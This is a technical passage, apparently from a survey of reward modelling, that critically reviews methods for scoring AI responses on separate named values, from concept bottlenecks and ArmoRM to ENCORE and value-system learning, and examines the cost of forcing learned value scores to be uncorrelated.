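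For leakage to count as benign, the additional outputs must retain the task information that the concepts leave out, and the information about each concept must sit in a known part of the representation that a user can change. Ordinary training doesn't achieve this. When Espinosa Zarlenga corrected the concepts in a model with many additional outputs, its species predictions didn't improve. Corrections did improve them once training included another loss term, which penalises errors in the species prediction made when true labels replace the predicted concepts. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the model's five largest weights then matched those of the strict bottleneck, compared with 2.0 without the additional loss. Two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starts shared 4.5 on average.

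A reward model could apply this idea by adding a remainder u to the weighted sum, making the overall score w·R + u. In the patient example, B's advantage in accuracy would appear as u = 0.3, and its candour score could stay at 0.5. Developers could also see from u how much of the overall score the named values don't explain.

The bird experiments give less reason to tolerate leakage in the named scores. A bird classifier uses its concepts to identify a species, but people want to use value scores on their own, with new weights or minimum thresholds. If accuracy has leaked into the candour score, a hospital that doubles the weight on candour also rewards accuracy more, and a vague but accurate answer may pass the candour threshold. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may help a model exploit misleading correlations.

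### ArmoRM's attributes and gate

ArmoRM (Wang et al., 2024) is an early language-model reward model whose overall score depends only on attribute scores. Wang and colleagues froze an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had already been trained on overall preferences. They then fitted a linear regression from its features to ratings of 19 attributes in eight datasets, after rescaling all ratings to between 0 and 1. Helpfulness appears twice among the attributes because HelpSteer's human raters and GPT-4, which rated UltraFeedback's responses, followed different instructions.

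A second network, the gate, sets the weights. It takes the prompt's features as input and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to one. The overall score is

R = g(prompt)·r′,

where g is the list of weights and r′ is the list of attribute scores after a correction for verbosity. Wang and colleagues trained the gate with the Bradley–Terry loss on ten preference datasets and kept everything else fixed, apart from a scaling constant. This gives some protection against leakage. The gate doesn't receive the response, so it can't favour one response over another except through the attribute scores, and the preference loss can't change those scores.

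The correction subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute:

r′_k = r_k − λ_k r_verbosity.

Here λ_k is the size of the correction, not a loss weight. Wang and colleagues chose it so that the corrected score had zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. If λ_k is 0.6 for helpfulness, and one response leads by 0.5 on both helpfulness and verbosity, its lead on helpfulness shrinks to 0.2. The correction is necessary because a gate without negative weights can't cancel a preference for length that all the attributes share. But it uses the same λ_k for every prompt, so it penalizes length just as much when a question needs a long answer.

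General quality can still influence the overall score through the value scores in two ways. The backbone had learned to predict overall preferences, so every attribute's regression could use features that reflect general quality. Several of the 19 attributes are also overall judgements, including UltraFeedback's overall score and another dataset's rating of overall quality. If the gate gives these much of the weight, we can learn little about honesty or safety from the gate's weights.

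On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its backbone and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters. Most of the gain over the backbone model came from difficult chat, where accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8%, and reasoning, where it rose from 86.4% to 97.3%. Wang and colleagues didn't report how accurate the individual attributes were. *reward-lens* later compared ArmoRM's reward with six directions in its features, such as hedging and agreement. The largest cosine similarity was 0.08 for ArmoRM and 0.34 for a Skywork reward model. ArmoRM's reward might be spread over many attributes, or it might depend on something none of the six directions captures.

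### A concept bottleneck with selected labels

In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) criticise ArmoRM for repeating attributes, taking its labels unevenly from different datasets, using a backbone already trained on preference data, and not testing the attribute scores. They designed a model with ten concepts, including helpfulness, honesty, safety and readability, and labelled every pair of responses on all ten.

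The model passes each prompt and response through a language model, LLaMA-2 7B. A small network uses the resulting features to compute a mean μ_k and a variance σ_k² for each concept, so each concept score comes with a measure of its uncertainty. Another small network computes the weights from the prompt, and the overall score is the weighted sum of the concept scores. The training loss adds the cross-entropy on overall preferences to the cross-entropy on labels for which response is better on a concept, with equal weight by default. Because the two losses train the concept scores together, the preference loss can add information to them. ArmoRM prevents this by training in separate stages.

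To save on labelling, the method selects which pair to label next on which concept. It looks for the label with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the averages are over versions of the model that all fit the data so far. Suppose half of these versions give B a 90% chance of being kinder than A, and the other half give it 10%. The average prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 0.69, but each version's own entropy is only 0.33. The gain is 0.37, because a label would show which versions are wrong. If every version predicts 50%, both terms are 0.69 and the gain is zero, so the method wouldn't select that pair for labelling. Laguna and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, so a program that maximised their formula as printed would pick the least informative labels.

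Laguna and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o judging which response was better on each concept. In each round, they acquired 320 labels and retrained the model. They compared choosing labels by expected information gain with three alternatives: choosing at random, by the model's variance on a concept, and by a mixture of that variance and the concept's influence on the overall score. Over five repetitions, expected information gain improved concept accuracy fastest. The mixture came second, and variance alone made little difference. Accuracy on overall preferences was about the same for all four.

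These results support the selection method more than the bottleneck itself, because the experiment didn't include an ordinary reward model for comparison. Laguna and colleagues also calculated the preference labels as a linear combination of the ten concept labels, so the preference labels weren't independent judgements and no relevant value was missing. That removes the main reason for leakage, an advantage that a model trained on people's actual preferences wouldn't have.

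When Laguna and colleagues replaced LLaMA-2 7B with Llama-3-8B, more concept labels brought little or no improvement. The newer model's features already had strong linear correlations with the concepts. The researchers suspect that Llama-3-8B had seen UltraFeedback during its original training, although it may simply have had better features.

### Weights from the prompt, features from the response

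The Variational Reward Model in *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also takes its weights from the prompt, but it represents the response with unlabeled features instead of scores on named values. One part of the model predicts a probability distribution over weights w for objectives such as honesty and helpfulness. Another predicts a distribution over the features z, which Liu and colleagues intend to capture qualities such as coherence. A decoder network then turns w and z into a reward.

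The model trains on a preference loss with penalties that keep both distributions close to fixed starting assumptions, plus λ times a supervision loss on the weights. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ to the prompt x, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(w, z⁺) − r(w, z⁻)) + KL(w) + KL(z⁺) + KL(z⁻) + λL_sup,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the two responses, and each KL term measures how far a predicted distribution has moved from its starting assumption. L_sup compares the predicted weights with target weights that Liu and colleagues derive from UltraFeedback's ratings. They take the preferred response's ratings, standardise each dimension to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and apply softmax so that the results add up to one.

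This treats a high score on a value as a sign that the value is important. The patient example shows that this can be misleading. If the dataset consisted of answers A, B and C, each would give the following targets when preferred.

| Preferred answer | Standardised candour | Standardised kindness | Target weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | 1.37 | −1.07 | 0.92 and 0.08 |
| B, gentle | −0.39 | −0.27 | 0.47 and 0.53 |
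| C, pure comfort | −0.98 | 1.34 | 0.09 and 0.91 |

A rater with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would usually prefer both A and C to B. Preferring A to B suggests that candour is nearly all that matters to this rater, and preferring C to B suggests the same about kindness, even though the prompt and the rater's priorities are identical in both cases.

The targets also don't depend on the rejected response. If both answers to an algebra question are completely safe, safety can't explain the preference, but the preferred answer's high safety score still raises safety's target weight. The difference between the two responses' ratings would be more informative, since a value can influence a choice only if the responses differ on it. Using only the preferred response's ratings works best when that response is unusually good on whatever matters for the prompt, as when it firmly refuses a dangerous request.

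With a 4-billion-parameter backbone, VRM picked the better response in 92.4% of pairs from a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary reward model. It also scored higher in all four RewardBench categories, with the largest gain in safety (85.4% against 76.7%). Language models trained against VRM mostly beat those trained against the ordinary reward model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, a model based on Qwen2.5-7B won 65.5% of comparisons against a reference model, up from 55.3%.

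Liu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the model's error rate and present it as tighter than an ordinary reward model's. But the limit includes about half the average total of the three KL terms per training pair, so more data doesn't make it shrink. If that total averages 2, the limit exceeds 100%.

Liu and colleagues removed the supervision on the weights by setting λ to 0. Accuracy did not drop noticeably, and language models trained against the reward did only slightly worse. They conclude that the framework can learn higher-level factors without supervision, and that supervision mainly makes the weights interpretable by tying each one to a named attribute.

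The first conclusion doesn't follow from the accuracy. Without L_sup, nothing distinguishes the weight for honesty from the weight for helpfulness. The decoder could swap, mix or ignore them and still predict the same preferences, as a linear mixture of candour and kindness does. Equal accuracy with and without supervision therefore shows that we can't use preference accuracy to tell a grounded model from an ungrounded one. Laguna and colleagues' results support this, because their four selection methods differed in concept accuracy but had about the same preference accuracy.

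The ablation doesn't show that the supervision failed either, since the supervision may have made the weights more meaningful without affecting the predictions. Checking this would require comparing the predicted weights with people's judgements of what matters for each prompt. A close match to the training targets wouldn't be enough, because the targets don't separate quality from importance.

### Should uncertain ratings count for less?

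A much simpler method sets the weights using only the distribution of the ratings. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Llama3-70B, rate responses from about 70,000 pairs in two safety datasets. It rated each response from 0 to 1 on ten safety rules, such as respect for privacy and not encouraging violence. For each rule, they calculated the entropy of its ratings, which is low when most responses get the same rating and highest when all ratings are equally common. They also measured how often the rule gave the higher rating to the response that people preferred. Rules with higher entropy tended to match people's preferences less often, with a correlation of −0.93.

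ENCORE therefore gives rule k the weight

w_k = exp(−H_k/τ) / (exp(−H₁/τ) + … + exp(−H_R/τ)),

where H_k is the rule's entropy, R is the number of rules and τ, set to 2 by default, controls how strongly entropy counts. Suppose one rule spreads its ratings evenly over ten levels, for an entropy of 2.30, and another gives 90% of responses one rating and 10% another, for an entropy of 0.33. Their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. Unlike ArmoRM's gate, the method needs no further training and uses the same weights for every prompt.

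| Method | RewardBench safety accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single head, Skywork starting weights | 82.7% |
| Ten heads, equal weights | 85.5% |
| Ten heads, gate modelled on ArmoRM's | 86.0% |
| Ten heads, entropy weights | 88.5% |

Most of the improvement over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, which covers requests that a model shouldn't answer. Accuracy on that task rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. Li and colleagues also report an advantage with another backbone, but that result needs checking. Its five task accuracies are identical to those of an experiment on the first backbone in an extended version of the paper, *ENCORE* (2025), yet the two overall figures differ (83.1% and 87.3%).

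Li and colleagues support the method with a theorem about ordinary Bradley–Terry training of the weights. The gradient for w_k is a sum over all pairs:

∂L/∂w_k = Σ D·(φ_k(A) − φ_k(B)).

Here φ_k is the rating on rule k, and D, which lies between −1 and 1, is the slope of the loss with respect to the predicted overall difference. If the rating differences are unrelated to which response people preferred, the positive and negative terms roughly cancel, so a weight that starts near zero stays there.

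This is correct for a rule whose ratings are random with respect to people's preferences, but the proof assumes that high entropy makes them random. Entropy measures how the ratings spread over all responses, and doesn't depend on which response in a pair got the higher rating. Suppose a rule uses ten levels equally often, the two responses in each pair are rated 1 and 2, or 3 and 4, and so on, and people always prefer the higher-rated response. The rule has the maximum entropy for ten levels and predicts every preference correctly. A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, although it can't distinguish any two responses. The extended paper describes constant ratings as unlikely in practice.

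The case for ENCORE therefore depends on the observed correlation. The correlation also held with a smaller rating model and with a set of 20 rules, where it was −0.89. However, all of these rules concern safety, and all the ratings come from language models.

Entropy weighting removes noise when ratings vary because the judge is guessing. This could happen with the rule that a response should condemn violence, which the extended paper singles out for its high entropy. If the question is about cooking, a judge has little basis for scoring the response 0.3 rather than 0.8 on this rule. But ratings can also vary widely because the responses really differ. Medical answers may range from evasive to completely frank, while almost all respect privacy. Entropy weighting would then give candour less weight than privacy, although candour distinguishes the answers far better.

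Training the weights on votes can also leave a contested value with almost no weight. If half the raters prefer answers that condemn violence and the other half find such answers preachy, their votes push the weight in opposite directions and it stays near zero, even though everyone cares about the issue. A value that matters greatly to a small minority also gets little weight. In both cases, the value's own score can still be correct, so a developer can restore its weight for a particular group. But if the developer drops the rule to save money, or passes on only the overall score, the disagreement is no longer visible.

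Two checks would help tell noise from disagreement. Rating the same responses again shows whether the judge is consistent, since guesses would change and real differences would mostly remain. The second check is to measure a rule's accuracy separately for different groups of raters. An overall accuracy near 50% can come from a rule that predicts nobody's preferences, or from one that predicts some people's preferences well and the opposite of what others prefer, and the separate measurements show which it is.

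## How are values and people's priorities among them learned together?

To measure a rule's accuracy separately for different groups of raters, developers need to know who belongs to which group. Andrés Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have developed methods that work this out from people's choices. The methods learn how well each behaviour serves each value and how much weight people give to each value. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does this for one agent (a person or a program acting for one) at a time. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) looks for groups of people with similar priorities. In their 2026 paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extend the search for groups to decisions that take many steps, and train a policy (a rule for choosing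 actions) to follow each group's priorities.

### The grounding function and the value system

For each value, an alignment function A gives every behaviour e a number that measures how well it serves that value. The grounding function is the list of these functions:

G(e) = (A₁(e), …, Aₘ(e)).

G(e) is therefore the reward vector of behaviour e. A person's value system ranks behaviours by the weighted sum w·G(e).

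The paper on agents illustrates this with a driver who chooses between two routes and cares about efficiency and sustainability. The scores for both values are negative because they measure the time and fuel used.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Overall, weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

This driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability but still takes the slower highway, because the highway's 0.8 advantage on sustainability is more than twice its 0.3 disadvantage on efficiency. The weights mean little without the units. If we measured time in units half as large, the efficiency scores would double to −3.6 and −4.2, and the same weights would favour the city route, with a total score of −9.2 against the highway's −9.6.

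The method also assumes that agents choose rationally by the weighted sum, and consider anything else only to break ties.

### Learning from comparisons of degree

Knowing which route is better on each value isn't enough to predict the driver's choice. The label "the city route is more efficient" fits a lead of either 0.3 or 0.5, but only the larger lead would make the driver take the city route. Observed behaviour can reveal even less. If an agent always chooses action a, any rewards that put a above b and c explain its behaviour, whatever the order of b and c.

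The paper on agents therefore uses labels that record how much better one trajectory is than another on a value. For trajectories τ and τ′, the label is

y = exp A(τ) / (exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′)) = σ(A(τ) − A(τ′)).

For the city route against the highway, y is 0.57 on efficiency and 0.31 on sustainability. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model's, but here y is an exact measure of degree and not the probability of a vote. A neural network for each value predicts a number p for each pair and minimises the loss

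−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p equals y. The difference between the two learned scores then equals the true difference.

Two propositions describe when the result is good enough. The first applies when the network can represent the true alignment function, training reaches the lowest possible loss, and a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories in the data. Each of these trajectories then has a learned score equal to its true score plus a constant, which is the same for all of them.

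The second proposition concerns equivalent groundings, which rank all trajectories in the same way under every set of linear weights. A learned grounding Ĝ is equivalent to the true grounding G if

Ĝ(τ) = bG(τ) + K,

where b is a positive number and K is a list of constants, one for each value. The constants cancel out when we compare two trajectories, and b multiplies every overall difference by the same amount:

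w·Ĝ(τ) − w·Ĝ(τ′) = b(w·G(τ) − w·G(τ′)).

Each value can have its own constant, but all the values must share the same b. Doubling only the efficiency scores would change the driver's route, as the change of units did. Exact labels prevent this because they fix every difference, so b is 1. They also rule out the mixtures of values that overall preferences allow. Those mixtures fit only if the weights change to compensate, but equivalent groundings must agree under the same weights.

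Neither proposition covers trajectories outside the data, but a third does if alignment is a linear function of p features. In that case, comparing p + 1 suitably varied trajectories with one another determines the alignment function for every trajectory, so four routes would be enough for roads with three features. The researchers expect to need many more in practice, because nobody knows beforehand whether the function is linear or which trajectories to choose.

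People can't easily report that one route is better to a degree of 0.57, so the paper suggests that they rate both trajectories and that developers put the ratings into the formula for y in place of the alignments. Ratings of 4 and 3 on a five-point scale give 0.73. The same opinion might become 8 and 6 on a ten-point scale, which gives 0.88. Larger differences do no harm if they grow equally for all values, since b allows for that. But if raters spread their ratings more widely for sustainability than for efficiency, the grounding gives sustainability too much influence at any given weights.

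### Inferring priorities from behaviour

Once the grounding is in place, the method infers an agent's weights from its behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that would explain how an agent acts. The algorithm starts from arbitrary weights, calculates how an agent with those weights would behave, and compares how often the predicted and real agents take each action in each state. It raises a value's weight if the real agent's behaviour serves that value better than the predicted behaviour does, and lowers the weight if it serves the value worse. It then repeats the calculation and comparison with the new weights until the predicted and real behaviour match.

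The researchers tested both stages in two simulated environments. In Firefighters, an agent deals with a fire in a tall building, and the values are professionalism and proximity, here meaning saving lives above all else. These values often conflict. For example, learning more about a building the agent knows poorly scores 1 on professionalism and −0.5 on proximity. Roadworld uses a network of 714 road segments from Shanghai, and its values are sustainability (low fuel use), comfort (worse on faster roads) and efficiency (short travel time).

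A program generated all the labels from the true rewards, comparing 10,000 pairs of trajectories in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld for each value. The researchers checked whether the learned and true groundings ranked 1,000 random pairs the same way under different weights. The two rankings matched on 98.7% to 99.5% of pairs in Firefighters for six sets of weights, including those that put all the weight on a single value, and on every pair in Roadworld for all ten sets.

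The perfect score in Roadworld is less impressive than the result in Firefighters. Roadworld's network received fuel use, discomfort and travel time as its three inputs, and each value was exactly one of these inputs, so the network only had to learn which one to use. Firefighters is a harder test because its rewards follow rules that depend on the situation. The good agreement under mixed weights also shows that the two values are scaled correctly relative to each other, which can't be seen by checking each value's ranking separately.

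With the learned grounding, the second stage recovered every Firefighters weight to within 0.002. For example, it estimated true weights of 0.2 and 0.8 as 0.201 and 0.800. As the weight on professionalism rose from 0 to 1, the average professionalism of the agents' behaviour rose from 4.25 to 4.91 and their average proximity fell from 3.50 to 2.92. The algorithm's predictions were within about 0.02 of these averages. But the algorithm received the agents' exact action probabilities, which an observer of real people would have to estimate from a limited number of decisions.

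In Roadworld, the algorithm reproduced the agents' routes perfectly but often got their weights wrong.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Random pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

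The agent in the first row doesn't care about fuel, but the algorithm gives sustainability a weight of 0.148. The researchers explain that fuel use and travel time are correlated across the road network, so several sets of weights lead to the same routes. The error is harmless as long as the correlation holds. If the city opened a fast road on which cars burned a lot of fuel, the learned weights could wrongly predict that this agent would avoid it. So even with a nearly perfect grounding, weights that explain a person's behaviour may not reflect their priorities.

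### One grounding for everyone, with several groups

In their 2025 paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start from the idea that a single set of weights can misrepresent a society, while a separate set for each person gives no overview. They therefore learn one grounding for everybody and a small number of clusters, each with its own weights. People compare options overall and on each value, and can answer only "first", "second" or "equal".

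Three measures define a good result:

- Coherence is the share of comparisons on single values that the grounding gets right.
- Representativeness is the share of a person's overall choices that their cluster's weights predict, averaged over people.
- Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar clusters disagree.

The aim is to maximise conciseness divided by (1 − representativeness), but only among groundings with the highest possible coherence. Adding clusters raises representativeness, but clusters that hardly differ lower conciseness.

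The algorithm alternates between assigning each person to the cluster whose weights best predict that person's choices and training the grounding and all the clusters' weights on a joint loss for the overall choices and the individual values. During training, it raises λ_k, the strength of value k's loss, when coherence on that value falls below the best level so far, and otherwise lets it decline. (The papers print the objective with a minus sign before the value losses, which would reward errors on the values, but the algorithm listed in the 2026 supplement has a plus.) The loss on overall choices also includes a term that pushes the most similar clusters apart, which may make groups look more different than the people in them are. To avoid getting stuck, an outer loop keeps several solutions in memory and randomly changes some of them, for instance by adding or removing a cluster.

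Learning values and priorities together compensates for labels that record which option is better on each value but not by how much. If people say only that the city route is more efficient and the highway more sustainable, score differences of any size in those directions fit the labels. People's overall choices then help determine how large the differences are relative to each other. But the overall choices can also push other information into a value score, as in a bottleneck model trained on both kinds of label at once. The multipliers keep the labelled comparisons in the right order but don't constrain pairs without a label.

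### Real choices between trains

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains). They assumed that three values guided these choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

The overall choices came from real people, but the researchers used rules to construct the comparisons on single values. A faster route was better for time and a cheaper one for cost. A route counted as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. In the 28% of pairs where neither route was better on both features, the rules didn't constrain how the model scored comfort.

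With a single cluster, the model had perfect coherence on all three values and predicted 80.7% of choices, but it gave comfort a weight of 0.99 and the other two values almost nothing. Taken literally, this means Swiss travellers hardly care about time or money. The researchers suggest that the model exploited the pairs without a comfort label. Its comfort score took all four features as input, so it could include time and cost in those pairs without contradicting any label. Perfect coherence therefore didn't guarantee that the comfort score measured only comfort.

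Three clusters gave a more believable picture. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Cluster | People | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Choices predicted | On business | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% |
| Everyone | 388 | | 84.5% | 9% | 8% |

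Even the two most similar clusters disagreed on about 43% of comparisons. The purpose of the trip, which the model didn't see in training, provides some outside evidence for the groups. Business travellers were more than twice as common in the time cluster as in the whole sample, and shoppers were about twice as common in the cost cluster. However, two thirds of the people are in the comfort cluster, and the comfort score is still loosely defined.

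The rise from 80.7% to 84.5% is also hard to interpret. The algorithm chose each person's cluster to fit the same choices used to measure representativeness, so some improvement would occur even if the groups were meaningless. The method did not settle the number of groups either. It always used as many clusters as it was allowed, up to 12. Two clusters scored best on the method's own criterion but predicted only 81.5% of choices, so the researchers preferred three.

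### Asking for new comparisons during training

Rewards learned from a fixed set of trajectories may be wrong for behaviour that the data don't cover, and a policy trained on those rewards can end up there. The 2026 paper on societies therefore collects new comparisons while the policy is learning. Its algorithm, SVSL-P, works as follows:

1. It fits a grounding and clusters to an existing set of comparisons, until representativeness and the coherence of every value reach 85%.
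2. It picks the weights of one cluster at random and takes an action in the environment, usually the one that the current policy recommends for those weights. It stores the result together with the reward vector that the current grounding gives it.
3. At regular intervals, it selects pairs of trajectories from this experience and presents them to a random group of agents. Each agent compares every pair overall, by its own priorities, and on each value.
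4. It reassigns the agents to clusters, retrains the grounding and the weights on the new answers, and merges clusters whose weights are nearly the same. It then recalculates the rewards of the stored experience.
5. It updates the policy, a single network that takes weights as an input and can therefore act for any cluster. This update happens after every action, whether or not there are new comparisons.

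The researchers used a smaller version of Firefighters, with 15 simulated agents and five different sets of weights. In the second environment, Multivalued Car, a car must reach its destination (achievement), respect pedestrians (safety) and avoid bumpy areas (comfort). This environment had 28 simulated agents and 14 sets of weights. All the answers came from the true rewards, and the researchers kept half of each agent's original comparisons for testing.

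They compared SVSL-P with SVSL, which learns only from the fixed data and trains a policy afterwards, and with PbMORL, an algorithm that Mu, Luan and Jia published in 2024. Like SVSL-P, PbMORL collects new comparisons, but it needs an overseer who can answer according to any weights it specifies. The values can be distinguished from its data because the weights behind each answer are known, but few people could judge as if they held someone else's exact priorities. Policies trained on the true rewards served as a reference for what was achievable. In the table, utility loss is the largest amount, across all sets of weights, by which the policies for the learned clusters fall short of the reference policies.

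| Measure | SVSL | PbMORL | SVSL-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: overall choices predicted | 91.5% | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Professionalism comparisons correct | 86.0% | 86.3% | 96.7% |
| Proximity comparisons correct | 85.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| Utility loss | 46.7 | 1.24 | 0.17 |
| Car: overall choices predicted | 77.1% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Achievement comparisons correct | 77.5% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
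| Safety comparisons correct | 68.2% | 75.0% | 88.3% |
| Comfort comparisons correct | 62.8% | 64.9% | 74.8% |
| Utility loss | 18.6 | 1.78 | 1.52 |

SVSL's results in Firefighters support the case for new comparisons. It predicted 91.5% of choices in the test data, but the policies trained on its rewards were useless. In the car environment, methods could predict most overall choices and still get individual values wrong. PbMORL predicted 89.0% of overall choices, but its comfort score was wrong in more than a third of comparisons. Even SVSL-P's comfort score was wrong in a quarter.

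SVSL-P found four or five clusters in Firefighters, close to the true five, but only four to six in the car environment, which had 14 sets of weights. Some of its clusters had different weights but led to the same behaviour. In Firefighters, only 47.1% of the clusters' weights produced a policy that exactly matched one of the best trade-offs, although most came close. The figure for exact matches with PbMORL was 40.8%.

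Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe their method as less demanding than PbMORL because each agent answers only for itself. The questions are easier, but there are many of them. The settings for Firefighters imply 400 rounds, in each of which 11 agents judge 300 pairs three times, once overall and once on each of two values. That makes about 4 million judgements, or some 264,000 per agent. They acknowledge that real applications would have to use far fewer queries.

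### Do people share the meaning of a value?

All three papers assume that people share a meaning for each value. The researchers give the example of medicine, and also argue that nobody could compare people's priorities without shared meanings. For example, two people's weights of 0.6 on kindness are comparable only if both people mean the same thing by kindness. The 2025 paper adds that people acquire their values by growing up in a society, so those who share a background should understand them similarly. The paper on agents accepts that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies, and the 2026 paper on societies proposes research on separate groundings for different agents.

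If the assumption fails and people disagree about what a value means, the method can mistake that disagreement for a difference in priorities. In the patient example, someone may prefer the plain answer A because they believe it is kinder. A model whose shared kindness score favours B can explain this choice only by giving the person a high weight on candour. Low coherence can be a partial warning of this problem, because if a third of the people reverse the majority's judgements of kindness, no single grounding can agree with more than two thirds of the answers on average. But the experiments don't show how often this happens, because in each of them all the judgements on a value came from the same rule or the same true reward.

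### Does a weighted sum describe people's priorities?

The paper on agents defends linear weights as easy to interpret and flexible enough for trade-offs like the driver's. But linear weights can't express a preference for balance or set a minimum standard. Suppose three behaviours score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two values. With any weights that add up to one, the balanced behaviour scores 0.4 overall, while the better of the other two scores at least 0.5. No linear weights can therefore represent a person who chooses the balanced behaviour because they refuse to neglect either value. The researchers gave all the simulated agents linear weights, so none of them had such priorities.

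A neural network could combine the values more flexibly, but the researchers warn that it would seriously harm interpretability. They prefer to explore weights that depend on the context. For example, a driver might generally favour efficiency but prioritise sustainability in densely populated areas. A separate set of weights for each situation would still be interpretable.

The list of values also has to be complete before learning starts. The papers leave compiling it to other methods, such as surveys, conversations with the people affected, and analysis of texts. If the list omits something that matters, such as punctuality in the choice of trains, the scores for the listed values can end up partly reflecting it. The paper on agents notes that values change over time, so a fixed dataset will eventually go out of date.

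### Can people judge one value at a time?

The methods need judges who can put aside their overall preference and compare two options on a single value. The researchers have made the question easier, first by suggesting ratings in place of exact degrees and then, in the papers on societies, by asking only which option is better. But no person answered such a question in any of their experiments. Programs supplied all the answers in Firefighters, Roadworld and Multivalued Car, and in the train study people made only the overall choices. The results therefore show that the algorithms can learn from nearly ideal answers. In Peng and colleagues' study, people did compare mushrooms feature by feature, and they found this harder than choosing overall.

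Real judges may also show a halo effect, and coherence would reveal only some kinds of it. For example, travellers might rate the route they prefer overall as more comfortable than it is. Those who care most about cost would then exaggerate the comfort of cheap routes, and those who care most about time would exaggerate the comfort of fast ones. Their answers would conflict, which would lower coherence. But if all travellers had the same priorities, they would all make the same mistake, and coherence could still be perfect.

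## Should the learned values be forced to be uncorrelated?

Adding a training penalty that pushes a model's value scores to be uncorrelated usually does harm when people care about those values. Accurate scores are often correlated, because good responses tend to be good in several ways. The penalty is meant to counter halo effects, leakage and a shared backbone, which can all make the scores more alike than they should be. It makes more sense against a nuisance such as length, which developers don't want to reward at all.

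### Correlated values and entangled scores

The correlation between two values depends on which responses we look at, even when the scores are exact. Across the three answers in the patient example, the true scores for candour and kindness have a correlation of −0.89, because the blunt answer is unkind and the comforting one is evasive. Across answers by experienced doctors, the correlation might be 0.6, because these doctors tend to be both frank and considerate.

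Label errors can be correlated too, as *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* assumes in its theory. A penalty that drives the correlation between two scores to zero removes the real correlation between the values along with the spurious correlation from label errors.

### What it costs to remove a real correlation

Suppose candour V₁ and kindness V₂ have a correlation of 0.6, and both are standardised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. We can split kindness into a part that candour predicts and a remainder E that is uncorrelated with candour:

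V₂ = 0.6V₁ + 0.8E.

If E also has a variance of 1, its coefficient must be 0.8, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Now let the candour head be exact, and let S₂ be any kindness score that is uncorrelated with it. Then

corr(S₂, V₂) = 0.6 × corr(S₂, V₁) + 0.8 × corr(S₂, E) = 0 + 0.8 × corr(S₂, E) ≤ 0.8.

So the kindness score can have a correlation of at most 0.8 with true kindness. It reaches this limit only if it equals E, apart from its scale and zero point, and

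E = (V₂ − 0.6V₁)/0.8 = 1.25V₂ − 0.75V₁.

This score falls when an answer becomes more candid, so the penalty has created the entanglement it was meant to prevent. An answer that is one standard deviation above average in both kindness and candour scores 0.5. An answer that is average in kindness but one standard deviation below average in candour scores 0.75, so the less kind answer is ranked as kinder.

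In general, if two values have a correlation of ρ, the limit is √(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation between the values | Highest possible correlation of the second score with its own value |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 0.943 | 0.33 |

The last row uses the correlation between the helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2. If that correlation came entirely from the values themselves, making the two scores uncorrelated would remove most of one of them. Less is lost if neither score has to match its value exactly. When the values have a correlation of 0.6, each score can still have a correlation of 0.95 with its own value, but it must then subtract a third of the other value.

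The same calculation shows why a penalty can't replace missing labels. If only candour has labels, the overall votes are consistent with any kindness score of the form V₂ + tV₁. Requiring zero correlation gives t = −0.6, but the correct value is 0. The penalty would give 0 only if true candour and kindness were uncorrelated.

Some penalties act on the heads' coefficients instead of their scores. An orthogonality penalty such as (w₁·w₂)² pushes the coefficient vectors of two linear heads towards a right angle, but orthogonal heads can still have correlated scores. For example, heads with coefficients (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but if the two features have a correlation of 0.6, so do the scores. The penalty can also rule out correct heads. If the backbone's features are candour and the sum of candour and kindness, the heads that exactly measure candour and kindness are (1, 0) and (−1,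 1), which aren't orthogonal. The backbone would have to change its features before orthogonal heads could measure both values exactly.

### Conditional independence

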